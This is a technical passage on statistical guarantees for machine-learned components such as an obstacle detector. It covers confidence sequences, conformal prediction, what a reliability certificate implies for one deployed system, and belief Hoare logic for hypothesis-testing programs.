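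The team can avoid dividing δ by comparing all the candidates on one data set, choosing the best, and testing only that one on new images. StatCoder follows this pattern when it uses half of its examples to decide how to divide ε and the other half to set the final thresholds. But the team can use the new data set only once at the full δ, because testing the runner-up on it after the chosen candidate fails would be a second attempt.

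### Confidence sequences

Stopping as soon as the result looks good, as in the Chow–Robbins scheme, is also selection, among sample sizes. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a mistake of this kind in the correctness proofs of six published methods. A Markov decision process is a model in which a controller chooses actions and chance determines what happens next. The methods sample such a system, compute intervals for its unknown probabilities, and sample again if the result is not precise enough, but each round uses the full δ as if it were the only one.

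Kueffner and colleagues consider intervals that always contain the observed average and shrink at the best possible rate, such as Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson intervals. They prove that, for small enough δ, there are true probabilities for which the chance that these intervals are all correct, across every sample size, is zero. Someone who keeps sampling and checking the interval will therefore eventually see a wrong one. In practice, Kueffner and colleagues found no case where an existing implementation with the Hoeffding bound reliably failed, because that bound is so cautious.

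One repair is to plan the looks in advance and divide δ among them. Look i might receive 6δ/(π²i²), since these shares add up to δ. Halving the share at every look is also valid, but if the looks are evenly spaced, the shares shrink so fast that the confidence intervals never narrow to a point.

Treating every look as a separate risk wastes data, because the result after 1,001 images is nearly the same as after 1,000. A confidence sequence uses this connection. For the failure rate, it is a series of bounds ε₁, ε₂, … with

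Pr over data [ r(f) ≤ εₙ for every n ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every n" are inside the brackets, so the tester may stop at any time and for any reason. With an ordinary certificate, the guarantee holds only for one n chosen in advance.

A betting game shows how such a guarantee is possible. The team bets against the claim that the failure rate is 0.001 or more, starting with a stake of 1. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.001λ, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.999λ, where λ determines how boldly the team bets. If the failure rate is exactly 0.001, the average factor is

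0.999 · (1 + 0.001λ) + 0.001 · (1 − 0.999λ) = 1.

If the rate is higher, the average factor is below 1, so the team cannot expect to win against a bad detector. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the stake in such a game ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. The team can therefore issue the certificate as soon as the stake reaches 100, with δ = 0.01 no matter how often it checks.

With the largest bet, λ = 1/0.999, a single failure loses the whole stake, and the stake reaches 100 after 4,603 correct answers in a row. This is the failure-free test. With half that λ, a failure halves the stake. The certificate then takes 9,204 correct answers if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 1,385 more. A detector with a failure rate of 0.0005 usually fails the failure-free test, but with the smaller bet it is practically certain to pass eventually, after about 30,000 images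 on average.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same game to certify agents. They tested it by simulating 8,000 series of 500 tasks with a success rate exactly at the limit, and allowed false certificates in at most 5% of the series. Across six values of λ, the highest observed rate of false certificates was 4.71%.

The saving in data can be large. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on a set of standard models. The only earlier method they considered sound needed, on average, 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their own best confidence sequence needed 1.3 times as many. That sequence bounds the value of an action directly, without first bounding the probability of each possible outcome.

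A confidence sequence remains valid however many times we check one component. Retraining the detector creates a new component with a new failure rate, so the stake must return to 1 and the new version needs its own share of δ.

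## Guarantees that average over the test data

A certificate bounds the failure rate, and a proof then turns that bound into a probability of wrong answers. A team that only needs a joint probability over the test data and the later runs can compute it in one step, without choosing ε or δ. The simplest case is the detector whose threshold t is the largest score among n = 4,603 images that contain an obstacle. As before, a failure is a missed obstacle, and P is the distribution of images that contain one.

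### The rank of a new score

The detector misses the obstacle in a new image exactly when the new score is larger than all n earlier ones. The n + 1 scores are independent draws from one distribution, so without ties each has the same chance of being the largest:

Pr over data and new image [ miss ] = 1/(n + 1) = 1/4,604 ≈ 0.00022.

Ties only reduce this probability, because a score equal to t is not a miss. The result holds for every P and every network. A poor network leads to a high threshold and many false alarms, but not to a higher probability of a miss.

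This is a special case of conformal prediction, a method from the late 1990s that puts error bounds on the output of any predictive model. The general method scores every possible answer by how badly it fits the input and returns the set of answers that score at most a threshold. For an error level α, the threshold is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. By the same argument about ranks, the set misses the right answer with probability at most α. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, calls such sets marginally valid because the probability averages over the calibration data, the new input and its right answer.

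The argument needs only exchangeability, not independence. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, states the guarantee under this weaker assumption and points out that shuffling a fixed data set makes its examples exchangeable but not necessarily independent. A team loses exchangeability if it treats the calibration images differently from later ones, for example by calibrating two networks and keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration images. The guarantee then no longer follows. Explaining why is an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

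The marginal guarantee is a valid index for a program that calibrates the threshold and then uses it once. In aHL, the program can draw all n + 1 images in one command, and the sampling rule then gives an index of 1/(n+1) for assuming that the last score is not the largest. This index applies to the whole program, not to a call made after the calibration. For a single use, even the best split between ε and δ gives an index of 0.0020, about nine times 1/(n+1).

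### Several uses of one threshold

If the program uses the threshold K times, the union bound gives a total of K/(n+1). For independent images and continuous scores, the exact value also follows from ranks. At least one of the K new images exceeds t exactly when the largest of all n + K scores is among the new ones, which has probability

K/(n + K).

| Calls K | Best δ + Kε | Union bound K/(n+1) | Exact K/(n+K) |
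|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 10 | 0.0155 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.0217 | 0.0213 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.217 | 0.178 |

A team that wants a total of 0.01 for ten calls therefore needs 999 images, compared with about 7,640 for the best split.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact probability of any number of misses in a batch of future uses. Even if the images are independent, the uses are not, because they share one threshold, t. The probability that the second image is a miss, given that the first was, is 2/(n+2). This is about twice the unconditional probability, because a miss is evidence that t is too low. Misses therefore tend to occur together, which is why the exact probability of at least one miss is below the union bound. The difference is small when K is much smaller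 than n. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if α and K stay fixed while the calibration set grows, the uses become nearly independent, and no correction can do much better than the union bound.

The exact formula does not apply to the braking program, because successive images of one road depend on each other. The union bound still applies, because each image on its own is exchangeable with the calibration images. If the program influences its inputs and κ = 5 at every call, each miss probability rises by at most a factor of five, and the bound for ten calls is 50/4,604 ≈ 0.011. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the bound for the same case was 0.06.

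Calibrating on whole runs avoids the union bound over calls. Suppose the team records 460 independent runs of the braking program, each with ten obstacle images, and scores each run by the largest of its ten image scores. A new run then contains a miss with probability at most 1/461, again 0.0022, however strongly the images within a run depend on each other. The threshold is still the largest of all the image scores. Geng and colleagues describe the same choice for control loops. Calibrating each of T time steps at error level α/T gives a valid bound for the whole run, but the bound becomes too loose to be useful as T grows, so newer methods treat a whole run as one data point.

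### Where the saving comes from

Let r(t) be the miss rate at threshold t. For a given threshold, K calls include a miss with probability at most K·r(t). The average of r(t) over the calibration data is the probability that one new image is a miss, which is 1/(n+1), so the bound averages to K/(n+1).

The two-number bound δ + Kε uses the same thresholds, but replaces each miss rate with one of two cruder values. It counts every threshold with r(t) ≤ ε as if its miss rate were exactly ε, and every other threshold as if it were certain to fail. For ten calls and the best split, with ε = 0.00133, this has the following effect:

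| Thresholds | Contribution to δ + Kε | Contribution to the average of K·r(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at most 0.00133 | 0.0133 | 0.00214 |
| Miss rate above 0.00133 | 0.0022 | 0.00003 |
| Total | 0.0155 | 0.0022 |

Most of the reduction comes from the good thresholds, whose typical miss rate is far below ε. The bad thresholds also do less harm than in the bound, which uses a failure probability of 100% for them. Their miss rates are mostly just above ε, so ten calls fail with probability about 1.5%. Since the best split totals about (K/n)·(1 + ln(n/K)), averaging removes the factor 1 + ln(n/K), which is 7.1 here.

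Eris can follow this calculation directly, by giving each threshold K·r(t) credits for the calls. With the scores rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, a threshold x has miss rate 1 − x, and the largest of n scores has density n·x^(n−1). The proof therefore has to start with

∫₀¹ n·x^(n−1) · K(1 − x) dx = K/(n + 1)

credits. If the K images are independent, 1 − x^K credits are enough for threshold x, and the integral becomes K/(n+K). Neither proof needs a separate δ.

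### Passing the test and then failing

The original detector, with no threshold to set, has a fixed failure rate r, and the team deploys it only if it passes n tests without a failure. The probability that it passes and then fails on its next run is

r · (1 − r)^n.

The first factor is small for a good detector, and the second is small for a bad one. Their product is largest at r = 1/(n+1), where it is about 1/(e(n+1)), with e ≈ 2.718. For 4,603 tests, this maximum is about 0.00008.

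| Failure rate r | Passes the test | Passes, then fails on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 63% | 0.00006 |
| 0.00022 | 37% | 0.00008 |
| 0.0005 | 10% | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 0.00001 |
| 0.002 | 0.01% | 0.0000002 |

Using this bound doesn't require knowing r, because 0.00008 is an upper bound for every row. For one call, the case split between good and bad detectors gave 0.0014 at best, because it had to use a single limit ε for all detectors.

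The rank argument explains why the result is smaller than 1/(n+1). The detector passes and then fails only if exactly one of the n + 1 runs is a failure and that run comes last. A single failure is equally likely to be in any position, so

Pr [ passes, then fails ] = Pr [ exactly one failure in n + 1 runs ] / (n + 1).

For independent runs, the probability of exactly one failure is at most about 1/e, or 37%, whatever the failure rate. The threshold's bound does not include this factor because the team always deploys the detector after setting the threshold.

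With K calls the union bound gives about K/(en), which is 0.0008 for ten calls. For the braking program with three certified components, these joint probabilities add up as well:

10/(e · 4,603) + 10/(e · 23,024) + 1/(e · 4,603) ≈ 0.0010.

Adding the three δs to the index gave 0.043 for the same program and tests. Both numbers bound the probability that all three components pass and one of them then gives the program a wrong answer.

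### Conformal guarantees inside programs

A program can compute with conformal sets directly, instead of turning them into a yes or no as the detector does. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that counts the digits above 5 in a list of four handwritten digits. Conformal prediction returns the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The program runs on every combination and returns {2, 3}, because the second digit could be 0 or 8. If each set misses the true digit with probability at most α, the output set misses the true count with probability at most 4α.

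Their tool, SmartLabel, uses such sets to find the program a user has in mind from a few examples. If a network misclassifies one digit, an ordinary search can discard the right program, whereas a set-valued output usually still includes the user's answer. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, while earlier interactive methods found it in at most 65%. The number of combinations limits such programs in practice. A list of five images with four possible labels each has 1,024 combinations.

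In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) study networks that first recognise concepts, such as two digits, and then apply a logical rule, such as addition. They prove that if the set for concept j omits the true value with probability at most αⱼ, then all the sets together contain the true concepts with probability at least 1 − Σαⱼ. If the rule is correct, the sums derived from the digit sets include the true sum with at least the same probability. They also calibrate a set of sums directly and keep only the sums that appear in both sets. With many concepts, each αⱼ has to be small for this union bound to be useful, which makes the sets larger and the answers vaguer.

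In control systems, the conformal bound usually limits the size of an error. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys its use for designing controllers, monitoring systems while they run, and verifying them beforehand. Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the perception error over a whole run with probability at least 1−α. A second tool then computes every state the system can reach while the error stays within the bound. If none of these states is unsafe, a run is unsafe with probability at most α. The second step is a proof and adds nothing to the failure probability, so α is a valid index for a program that calibrates the bound and then runs the system once.

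### The threshold that the team obtained

A marginal guarantee averages over inputs, as a certificate does. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages at an error level of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the average error rate was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. Calibrating the two classes separately gave 5.1% and 5.2%. Vovk also proves that, without assumptions about P and when inputs vary continuously, any method with a guarantee for every single input must return nearly useless sets. Colombo uses Markov's inequality to derive a weaker guarantee that always holds, namely that at most a fraction q of inputs can have an error probability above α/q. For the detector's threshold, at least 99% of obstacle images therefore have a miss probability of at most 0.022, averaged over the calibration data.

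Unlike a certificate, the marginal guarantee also averages over calibrations. Suppose 1,000 teams each draw their own 4,603 images and set a threshold. The average miss rate across the teams is 0.00022, but each team has only one threshold, and the guarantee by itself doesn't limit how high that threshold's miss rate can be.

For independent images and continuous scores, the formula that gave δ for this threshold also gives the distribution of these miss rates:

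Pr over data [ r(t) > x ] = (1 − x)^n.

| Share of teams | Miss rate of their threshold |
|---|---|
| 50% | above 0.00015 |
| 37% | above 0.00022, the marginal guarantee |
| 10% | above 0.0005 |
| 1% | above 0.001 |

The last row is the certificate with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The marginal guarantee is the mean of this distribution, and the certificate describes its upper tail. A team can therefore state both for the same threshold, using the same images.

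The general result covers thresholds that allow some misses on the calibration data. If t is the g-th largest score, r(t) exceeds x exactly when fewer than g of the n scores lie in the top fraction x of the score distribution. The probability of this is binomial, so r(t) has the Beta distribution with parameters g and n + 1 − g, whose mean is g/(n+1). Vovk uses the binomial probability to turn a marginal guarantee into one with ε and δ. His condition is StatCoder's formula with k = g − 1.

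Two calibrations with the same marginal guarantee can have very different tails. With 46,039 images and the tenth-largest score as the threshold, the average miss rate is still 1/4,604, but the rate that only 1% of teams exceed falls from 0.001 to 0.0004, because a threshold based on ten high scores varies less than one based on a single score. Marques F. calculates that, at an error level of 5%, keeping the long-run error rate between 4% and 6% with 99% probability takes 3,132 calibration examples. The 999 images that were enough for a joint probability of 0.01 over ten calls give an average miss rate of 0.001, and 37% of teams that calibrate on that many images get a higher rate.

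The conversion needs independent images, whereas exchangeability was enough for the marginal guarantee. Suppose a team shuffles a fixed collection of 4,604 images whose scores all differ, calibrates on the first 4,603 and uses the detector on the last. The probability of a miss over the shuffles is exactly 1/4,604. But once the first 4,603 images are known, so is the last, and the probability of a miss is either 0 or 1.

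Even with independent data, some conformal methods have a marginal guarantee but no useful limit on bad calibrations. The methods above keep the calibration data separate from the data used to train the network, whereas full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a scoring rule for full conformal prediction that depends on a remainder computed from the whole data set, much like the checksum in the contrived selection procedure. With this rule, every later prediction is wrong for nearly a fraction α of all data sets. At α = 0.05 and with plenty of data, about one team in twenty would have a system that always fails, even though the 5% marginal guarantee holds. Scoring rules used in practice may well do better, but we cannot infer that from the marginal guarantee alone.

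## What a certificate says about one deployed system

The guarantees for certificates and thresholds all involve a probability over test data that the team has not yet drawn. By the time a vehicle is on the road, the team has drawn its 4,603 images, the detector has passed, and the certificate bounds the failure rate at 0.001. The test result is now fixed, but the next image is still random, and the detector will get it wrong with probability r(f). Statisticians disagree about whether the 99% confidence still applies to this particular detector.

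### Neyman's answer

Neyman (1937) considered this situation in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, which set out the theory of confidence intervals. A statistician has drawn a sample and calculated, at 99% confidence, that an unknown value lies between 1 and 2. Neyman asked whether the probability that it lies there is now 99%, and replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative". The value is a constant, so the probability is 1 if it lies between 1 and 2, and 0 if it does not.

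Neyman compared such a value to the thousandth decimal of π. Most people don't know this digit, but no random experiment determines it. A digit picked at random from the expansion of π, however, does have a probability of being a 7. Similarly, r(f) is a constant for the detector in this vehicle, while the failure rate of a detector picked at random from a warehouse would be a random variable.

On this reading, the judgment with index 0.001 for one call, or 0.01 for ten, is either true or false of the deployed detector, and the 99% describes the rule that the testers followed. Neyman justified following the rule by its long-run record. A statistician who always applies it will be right in about 99% of cases, even if each case is a different problem, provided that each calculation is correct and uses the same confidence. Neyman compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance,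 and the unknown constants to the gamblers' bets. The organiser's share of wins is the same however the gamblers bet, but knowing that the roulette ball has stopped at number 1 doesn't help the organiser guess how they have bet.

Neyman accepts in the same paper that several theories of probability can be legitimate. He mentions that in Jeffreys's theory, earlier economic knowledge could give a claim about the average income in London in 1935 a probability between 0 and 1. Neyman's answer of 0 or 1 follows from the definition of probability he chose.

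Safety engineers who use classical confidence read it similarly. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain that 95% confidence means a vehicle worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. Because this explanation assumes that the vehicle is worse than the bound, it cannot give the probability that it is. That probability also depends on what people believed before the test, and it can take far fewer or far more miles to establish.

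### The next run of a detector that passed

The joint guarantees bound the probability that a detector passes its test and then fails. The owner of a vehicle already knows that the detector passed, and wants the probability of failure given that fact. If the runs are independent, this is

Pr [ next run fails | n tests passed ] = r · (1 − r)^n / (1 − r)^n = r.

Once a detector has passed its tests, the number of tests does not affect the probability that its next run fails. A detector that is wrong on half of all images passes 4,603 tests with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁸⁶, so the joint probability that it passes and then fails is far below the general bound of 0.00008. But if such a detector has passed, its next run still fails with probability 0.5.

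If a million such detectors each take a shorter test of ten runs, about 977 pass, and about 488 of those fail on the next run. The test removes nearly all the bad detectors but does not improve those that remain. Since the same calculation applies to every value of r, no bound below 1 on the conditional probability holds for all detectors.

The detector with r = 0.5 would almost never be among those that pass 4,603 tests, so nobody worries about it in practice. But how rare such detectors are among those that pass depends on which detectors people submit for testing.

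### False certificates among those issued

Suppose that teams submit 1,000 candidate detectors to the failure-free test. Of these, 900 have failure rates just above 0.001 and pass with probability 0.01. The other 100 are good, with failure rates of about 0.000023, and pass with probability 0.9. The expected results are:

| Candidates | Number | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the limit | 900 | 9 | 891 |
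| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 99 | 901 |

Nine of the 99 certificates are false, a rate of 9.1%, or about nine times δ, even though every team ran the test correctly. Neyman's long-run guarantee still holds because it covers all 1,000 results. The 901 candidates that fail receive the trivial bound ε = 1, which is always true, so 991 of the 1,000 bounds are true. But nobody uses a candidate with a bound of 1 in a vehicle, so buyers see only the other 99.

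The same problem arises with randomised algorithms that occasionally give a wrong answer. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, show that a "yes" from a highly reliable algorithm is evidence for a claim but does not by itself make the claim probable, because that also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. In one of their examples, the algorithm answers "yes" with probability at least 0.999 if the claim is true and at most 0.001 if it is false. After a "yes", the claim has a probability of at least 90% if it started with at least 1%. If it started at 0.1%, a "yes" may raise it only to 50%.

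For the detectors, the share of false certificates depends on how many candidates are good and on how bad the others are. In the next table, good candidates again pass with probability 0.9:

| Share of good candidates | False certificates if the rest are just above 0.001 | False certificates if the rest have r = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 52% | 1.1% |
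| None | 100% | 100% |

The last column is much lower because clearly worse detectors pass far more rarely. At r = 0.003, only about one in a million passes. Unless good candidates are extremely rare, most false certificates therefore belong to detectors that only just miss the limit. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the 99 certified detectors have an average failure rate of about 0.00011, a ninth of the certified bound, even though nine of the certificates are false. The 9% chance of getting a false certificate matters less to a buyer who cares about the average failure rate than to one who needs the bound to hold for the detector they buy, for instance because a regulation sets a limit of 0.001 for each vehicle.

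The share of false certificates also rises if good detectors often fail the test. If each of the 100 good detectors had a failure rate of 0.0005, only 10 of them would pass, and 9 of the 19 certificates would be false.

### A coin that has already landed

Halpern and Tuttle's *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (1993) discusses a simpler case of the same dispute. One person tosses a fair coin and looks at the result, which a second person cannot see. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. Afterwards, the second person could argue that it is still 1/2, because they have learned nothing new, or that it is now 0 or 1, because the coin has landed.

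Halpern and Tuttle show that each answer is right for a different betting opponent. They call a bet safe if the person accepting it will not lose money on average, whatever strategy the opponent uses. An even bet on heads is safe against someone who hasn't seen the coin either, but unsafe against the person who has looked at it, because that person can choose to offer the bet only when the coin shows tails. Neyman's answer of 0 or 1 suits an opponent who knows everything that has already happened.

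We can give the unseen coin a probability because its result came from a toss with known chances. Nobody has seen r(f) either, but nobody drew it from a known distribution, so the 99% is not a probability about its value. Halpern and Tuttle imagine that an adversary makes all choices without known chances, and they calculate probabilities only after fixing what the adversary chose. For the detector, the adversary chooses r(f), and the only probabilities are those of the test data and the later images.

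Suppose the team runs the test and seals the bound in an envelope. The bound is 0.001 if the detector passed and 1 if it failed. For every r(f), the bound is true with probability at least 0.99. A buyer can therefore pay 99 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the bound is true, without expecting to lose money. This holds even if the seller knows r(f), as long as the seller doesn't know the test result.

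Now the buyer opens the envelope and reads 0.001. The probability that this bound is true is 0 if the adversary chose r(f) = 0.002 and 1 if the adversary chose 0.0005, and no choice of r(f) makes it 99%. A seller who also knows the result and the mix of 1,000 candidates would gladly keep selling tickets for 99 cents, because after a pass they are worth 91 cents on average.

The 99% is thus an average over what the envelope might contain. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, prove a general result of this kind for systems in which every choice has a known probability. In their example, Alice wants to act at the same moment as Bob. She sends him two messages, each of which gets lost with probability 0.1, and Bob acts if he receives at least one. Alice always acts, so they succeed together with probability 0.99. Before they act, Bob also sends a reply that tells Alice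 whether he received anything, and this reply can get lost too:

| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob will act |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her beliefs average 0.99, the same as the guarantee, yet in 0.9% of cases she acts while certain that Bob will not. Zamir and Moses prove that the average belief when acting equals the guaranteed probability if the action and the condition satisfy an independence requirement, which usually holds in practice. In the example with 1,000 candidates, someone who knows the mix should believe the bound with probability 0.909 after a pass and 1 after a failure, which averages 0.991 over all candidates.

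A stricter guarantee limits how far beliefs can fall below the average. Zamir and Moses show that if the guaranteed probability is 0.9999, the agent's belief when it acts is at least 0.99 with probability at least 0.99. Applying this result to certificates again requires known probabilities for the candidates' failure rates.

### Confidence as a reason for belief

Many people feel that Neyman's answer leaves out something important, because a buyer has to decide about one vehicle. A detector that has passed on 4,603 test images does deserve more trust than one that has passed on 916, which is enough for only 60% confidence. Requiring one more image without a failure removes a larger fraction of the bad candidates than of the good ones, so it lowers the share of false certificates in any mix that contains both. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 79% of the certificates would be false after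 a test with 916 images, instead of 9%. Confidence can therefore rank failure-free tests of the same claim on similar candidates, even where it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true.

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, argue for the stronger conclusion that, under certain conditions, the confidence level also measures how far one should trust the single interval a statistician has calculated. Their criterion uses a betting market in which every player knows the data and the statistical model. One player sets the price of a bet that the interval contains the true value equal to the confidence level. By their criterion, the confidence applies to that interval if no other player can make a risk-free profit from this price.

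It does not always do so, as one of their examples shows. Each of two observations is equally likely to be θ−1, θ or θ+1, where θ is an unknown whole number. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger contains θ with probability 7/9, or about 78%. But the data themselves reveal more:

| Observations | How often this happens | The interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 2/3 | always |
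| Equal | 1/3 | in 1/3 of cases |

Suppose both observations are 3, and someone will still pay 78 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the interval is right. Another player can buy the same ticket on the market for 33 cents and sell it to them for a profit of about 44 cents, whatever θ is. If the observations are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, and 78 cents is too low a price. The 78% is correct on average but wrong for every pair of observations that can occur.

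Statisticians call a feature such as "the observations are equal" a relevant subset. On a relevant subset, the coverage is higher than the stated confidence for every possible true value, or lower for every possible true value. Pawitan and colleagues find the idea in R. A. Fisher's writings on probability and base their formal definition on Buehler's work of 1959. They prove that there are no relevant subsets if the confidence uses all the information in the data about the unknown value. Their exact result requires continuous data and some technical conditions. For discrete data, confidence and coverage agree only approximately, and the agreement improves as the sample grows.

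The exact theorem does not cover the detector's certificate, because counts of failures are discrete. The failure-free test has a relevant subset, the data sets with at least one failure, on which the bound is 1 and therefore always true. But no subset has lower coverage for every r(f), because a good detector's bound is true on all data sets. A player who knows only the test data therefore has no such subset to exploit against a buyer who still pays 99 cents after a pass, but a player who also knows that 90% of the candidates are bad has information that the buyer's price does not reflect.

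### The reference class problem

That extra knowledge leads to the main objection to applying the 99% to a single detector, which is that a detector belongs to many classes and the share of true bounds differs between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Pawitan and colleagues quote Venn, who noted in 1876 that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes.

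Suppose that experienced teams submitted 50 of the good candidates and 100 of the bad ones, and that newcomers submitted the rest. A certified detector from an experienced team then belongs to at least three classes:

| Class | Expected number | Share of true bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All test results | 1,000 | 99.1% |
| All certificates | 99 | 90.9% |
| Certificates of experienced teams | 46 | 97.8% |

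The share is 84.9% for newcomers' certificates. A narrower class usually fits the single case better but has less data. The narrowest class contains only this detector, so the answer is again 0 or 1.

The test images can also suggest a different class. Suppose that trailers parked across the road appear in slightly more than 0.1% of images under P, and that a detector gets exactly these images wrong. It passes only if its 4,603 test images include no trailers, which happens with probability just under 1%, within the limit set by δ. But a tester who looks through the images can notice that there are no trailers, when four or five would be normal. A detector with this fault receives a false certificate on every data set without trailers. If a detector's faults have nothing to do with trailers, their absence makes almost no difference. The right class therefore depends on the detector's faults,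 which the tester doesn't know.

The same problem arises when the vehicle is in use. If 1% of images are foggy and a detector with r(f) = 0.001 makes all its errors in fog, then it is wrong on 10% of foggy images. The certificate is still true, but a driver on a foggy road has good reason to use the 10% error rate.

Pawitan and colleagues answer the reference class problem by limiting the information to the observed data and the assumed statistical model, which settles the class if everyone accepts the limit. They acknowledge that a market cannot agree on a price when the players know they hold different information. This is normal in safety testing, where the developer knows how many earlier versions failed, the regulator knows how other applicants did, and the driver can see the weather. A model that records only the number of failures omits all of this, so the betting argument gives little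 support for treating 99% as the probability that a particular vehicle's certificate is true.

### What a regulator, a developer and a user can conclude

A regulator who sees every application is in much the same position as Neyman's organiser of a game of chance. On average, at most 1% of the detectors above the limit will pass, whatever the mix of applicants, so the expected number of false certificates from 1,000 applications is at most 10. If 99 applicants pass, the regulator can estimate that no more than about 10% of the certificates are false, and if 900 pass, no more than about 1.1%.

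A regulator can make this estimate without knowing how many candidates are good, but needs the total number of applications, including those that failed. That is a good reason to have teams register each test before they run it. The regulator can also ask for longer tests. With 6,905 images and δ = 0.001, about 86 of the 1,000 candidates would pass, and about one of those certificates would be false.

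A developer with many products can use the 99% in the same way, as long as each product has its own component and its own test. Among 200 such components, the expected number of false bounds is at most 2, again counting the trivial ones. If the developer instead builds one detector into 100 products, there is only one certificate, so its bound is false for all 100 products or for none. The expected number of products with a false bound is at most 1, but there is a probability of up to 1% that all 100 are affected at once. A developer planning for recalls should treat these two situations very differently. The developer may also have service records for earlier products, which show how often its certified components turned out to be worse than their bounds.

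The user of one machine cannot average over other products. The user can conclude that either r(f) is at most 0.001, or a bad detector has passed a test that such detectors pass at most 1% of the time. This doesn't make the first alternative 99% probable. The joint bound of δ + ε = 0.011 for the next answer also no longer applies once the user knows the test result. The user would learn more from the regulator's count of applications and certificates, and from separate test results for the roads and weather in which the vehicle will drive. To get a probability for this detector, the user also has to judge how good detectors like it were likely to be before the test.

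## Logics that treat a test result as belief

The user of one certified detector can conclude only that either r(f) is at most 0.001, or a bad detector has passed a test that such detectors rarely pass. *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) develops belief Hoare logic (BHL), a program logic whose conclusions have this form. A BHL proof shows that the tester has grounds, at a stated level, to believe that the failure rate is at most ε, but not that this belief is true.

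### Possible worlds and test histories

BHL deals with programs that run statistical hypothesis tests, in which the tester tries to support a claim, the alternative hypothesis, by rejecting a null hypothesis that contradicts it. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. For the detector, let the alternative φ be r(f) ≤ 0.001. A detector with r(f) = 0.001 gets through 4,603 images without a failure with probability 0.01. This probability is the p-value of a passed test and corresponds to the certificate's δ.

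Formulas in BHL are true or false in a possible world, which is the sequence of states a program has gone through. Each state contains the values of all variables, the last command and a test history, which lists every test run on each data set. The tester can observe the data and the history, but not the population the data were drawn from. The tester knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world that looks the same to the tester as the actual one. The tester considers φ possible, written Pφ, if φ is true in at least one such world.

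In simplified notation, a belief in φ at level δ is the formula

K( φ or L or not S ).

S means that the data are a random sample from a population that meets the test's requirements. L means that the p-value of the data is at most δ and that the history contains no other test. The tester therefore knows that either the alternative φ is true, the p-value is low by chance, or the test did not apply. Kawamoto and colleagues call this a belief because φ may be false, and they prove that a tester can believe a false φ at every level above 0.

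The tester can observe everything in L, so once the detector has passed its only test, L is true in every world that the tester cannot rule out. The whole formula is then true in those worlds too, whatever the value of r(f). The tester "believes" φ at level 0.01 even if the detector has a failure rate of 0.5 and passed only by extraordinary luck. A test with a p-value of 0.6 produces a belief at level 0.6. The formula records a test result and the claim that the test was meant to support, so its strength depends only on the level.

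The formula is also true when the test is pointless because the tester already knew φ, or knew that the data came from an unsuitable population. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore require a prior belief. Before the test, the tester must consider it possible that the alternative is true, and also possible that it is false although the data meet the requirements. This prior belief doesn't include a probability, so a tester who expects 1% of candidates to be good and one who expects 90% both start from Pφ and end with the same belief, although the share of false certificates differs greatly between the two cases.

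One-sided tests in BHL have a stricter requirement that does not suit the detector. Their null hypothesis is an equality, such as r(f) = 0.001. To test whether r(f) is lower, the tester must already know that it is not higher, which is what the team is trying to find out. A certificate needs the wider null hypothesis r(f) > 0.001, with a p-value that covers all these failure rates. This would be a small extension, since the probability of passing is largest at the limit r(f) = 0.001, where it is 0.01. The derivation of the belief would not prevent this extension, because it uses only the record of the test and not the prior belief.

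### Rules for one test and for several

Most rules of BHL are those of ordinary Hoare logic. An additional axiom covers the command that runs a test: it stores the p-value in a variable and adds 1 to a counter for that test and data set. From these, Kawamoto and colleagues derive rules for common situations:

| Situation | Resulting belief | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One test, with no earlier test in the history | φ | the p-value |
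| Two tests, to show that at least one alternative is true | φ₁ or φ₂ | at most p₁ + p₂ |
| Two tests, to show that both alternatives are true | φ₁ and φ₂ | at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂ |

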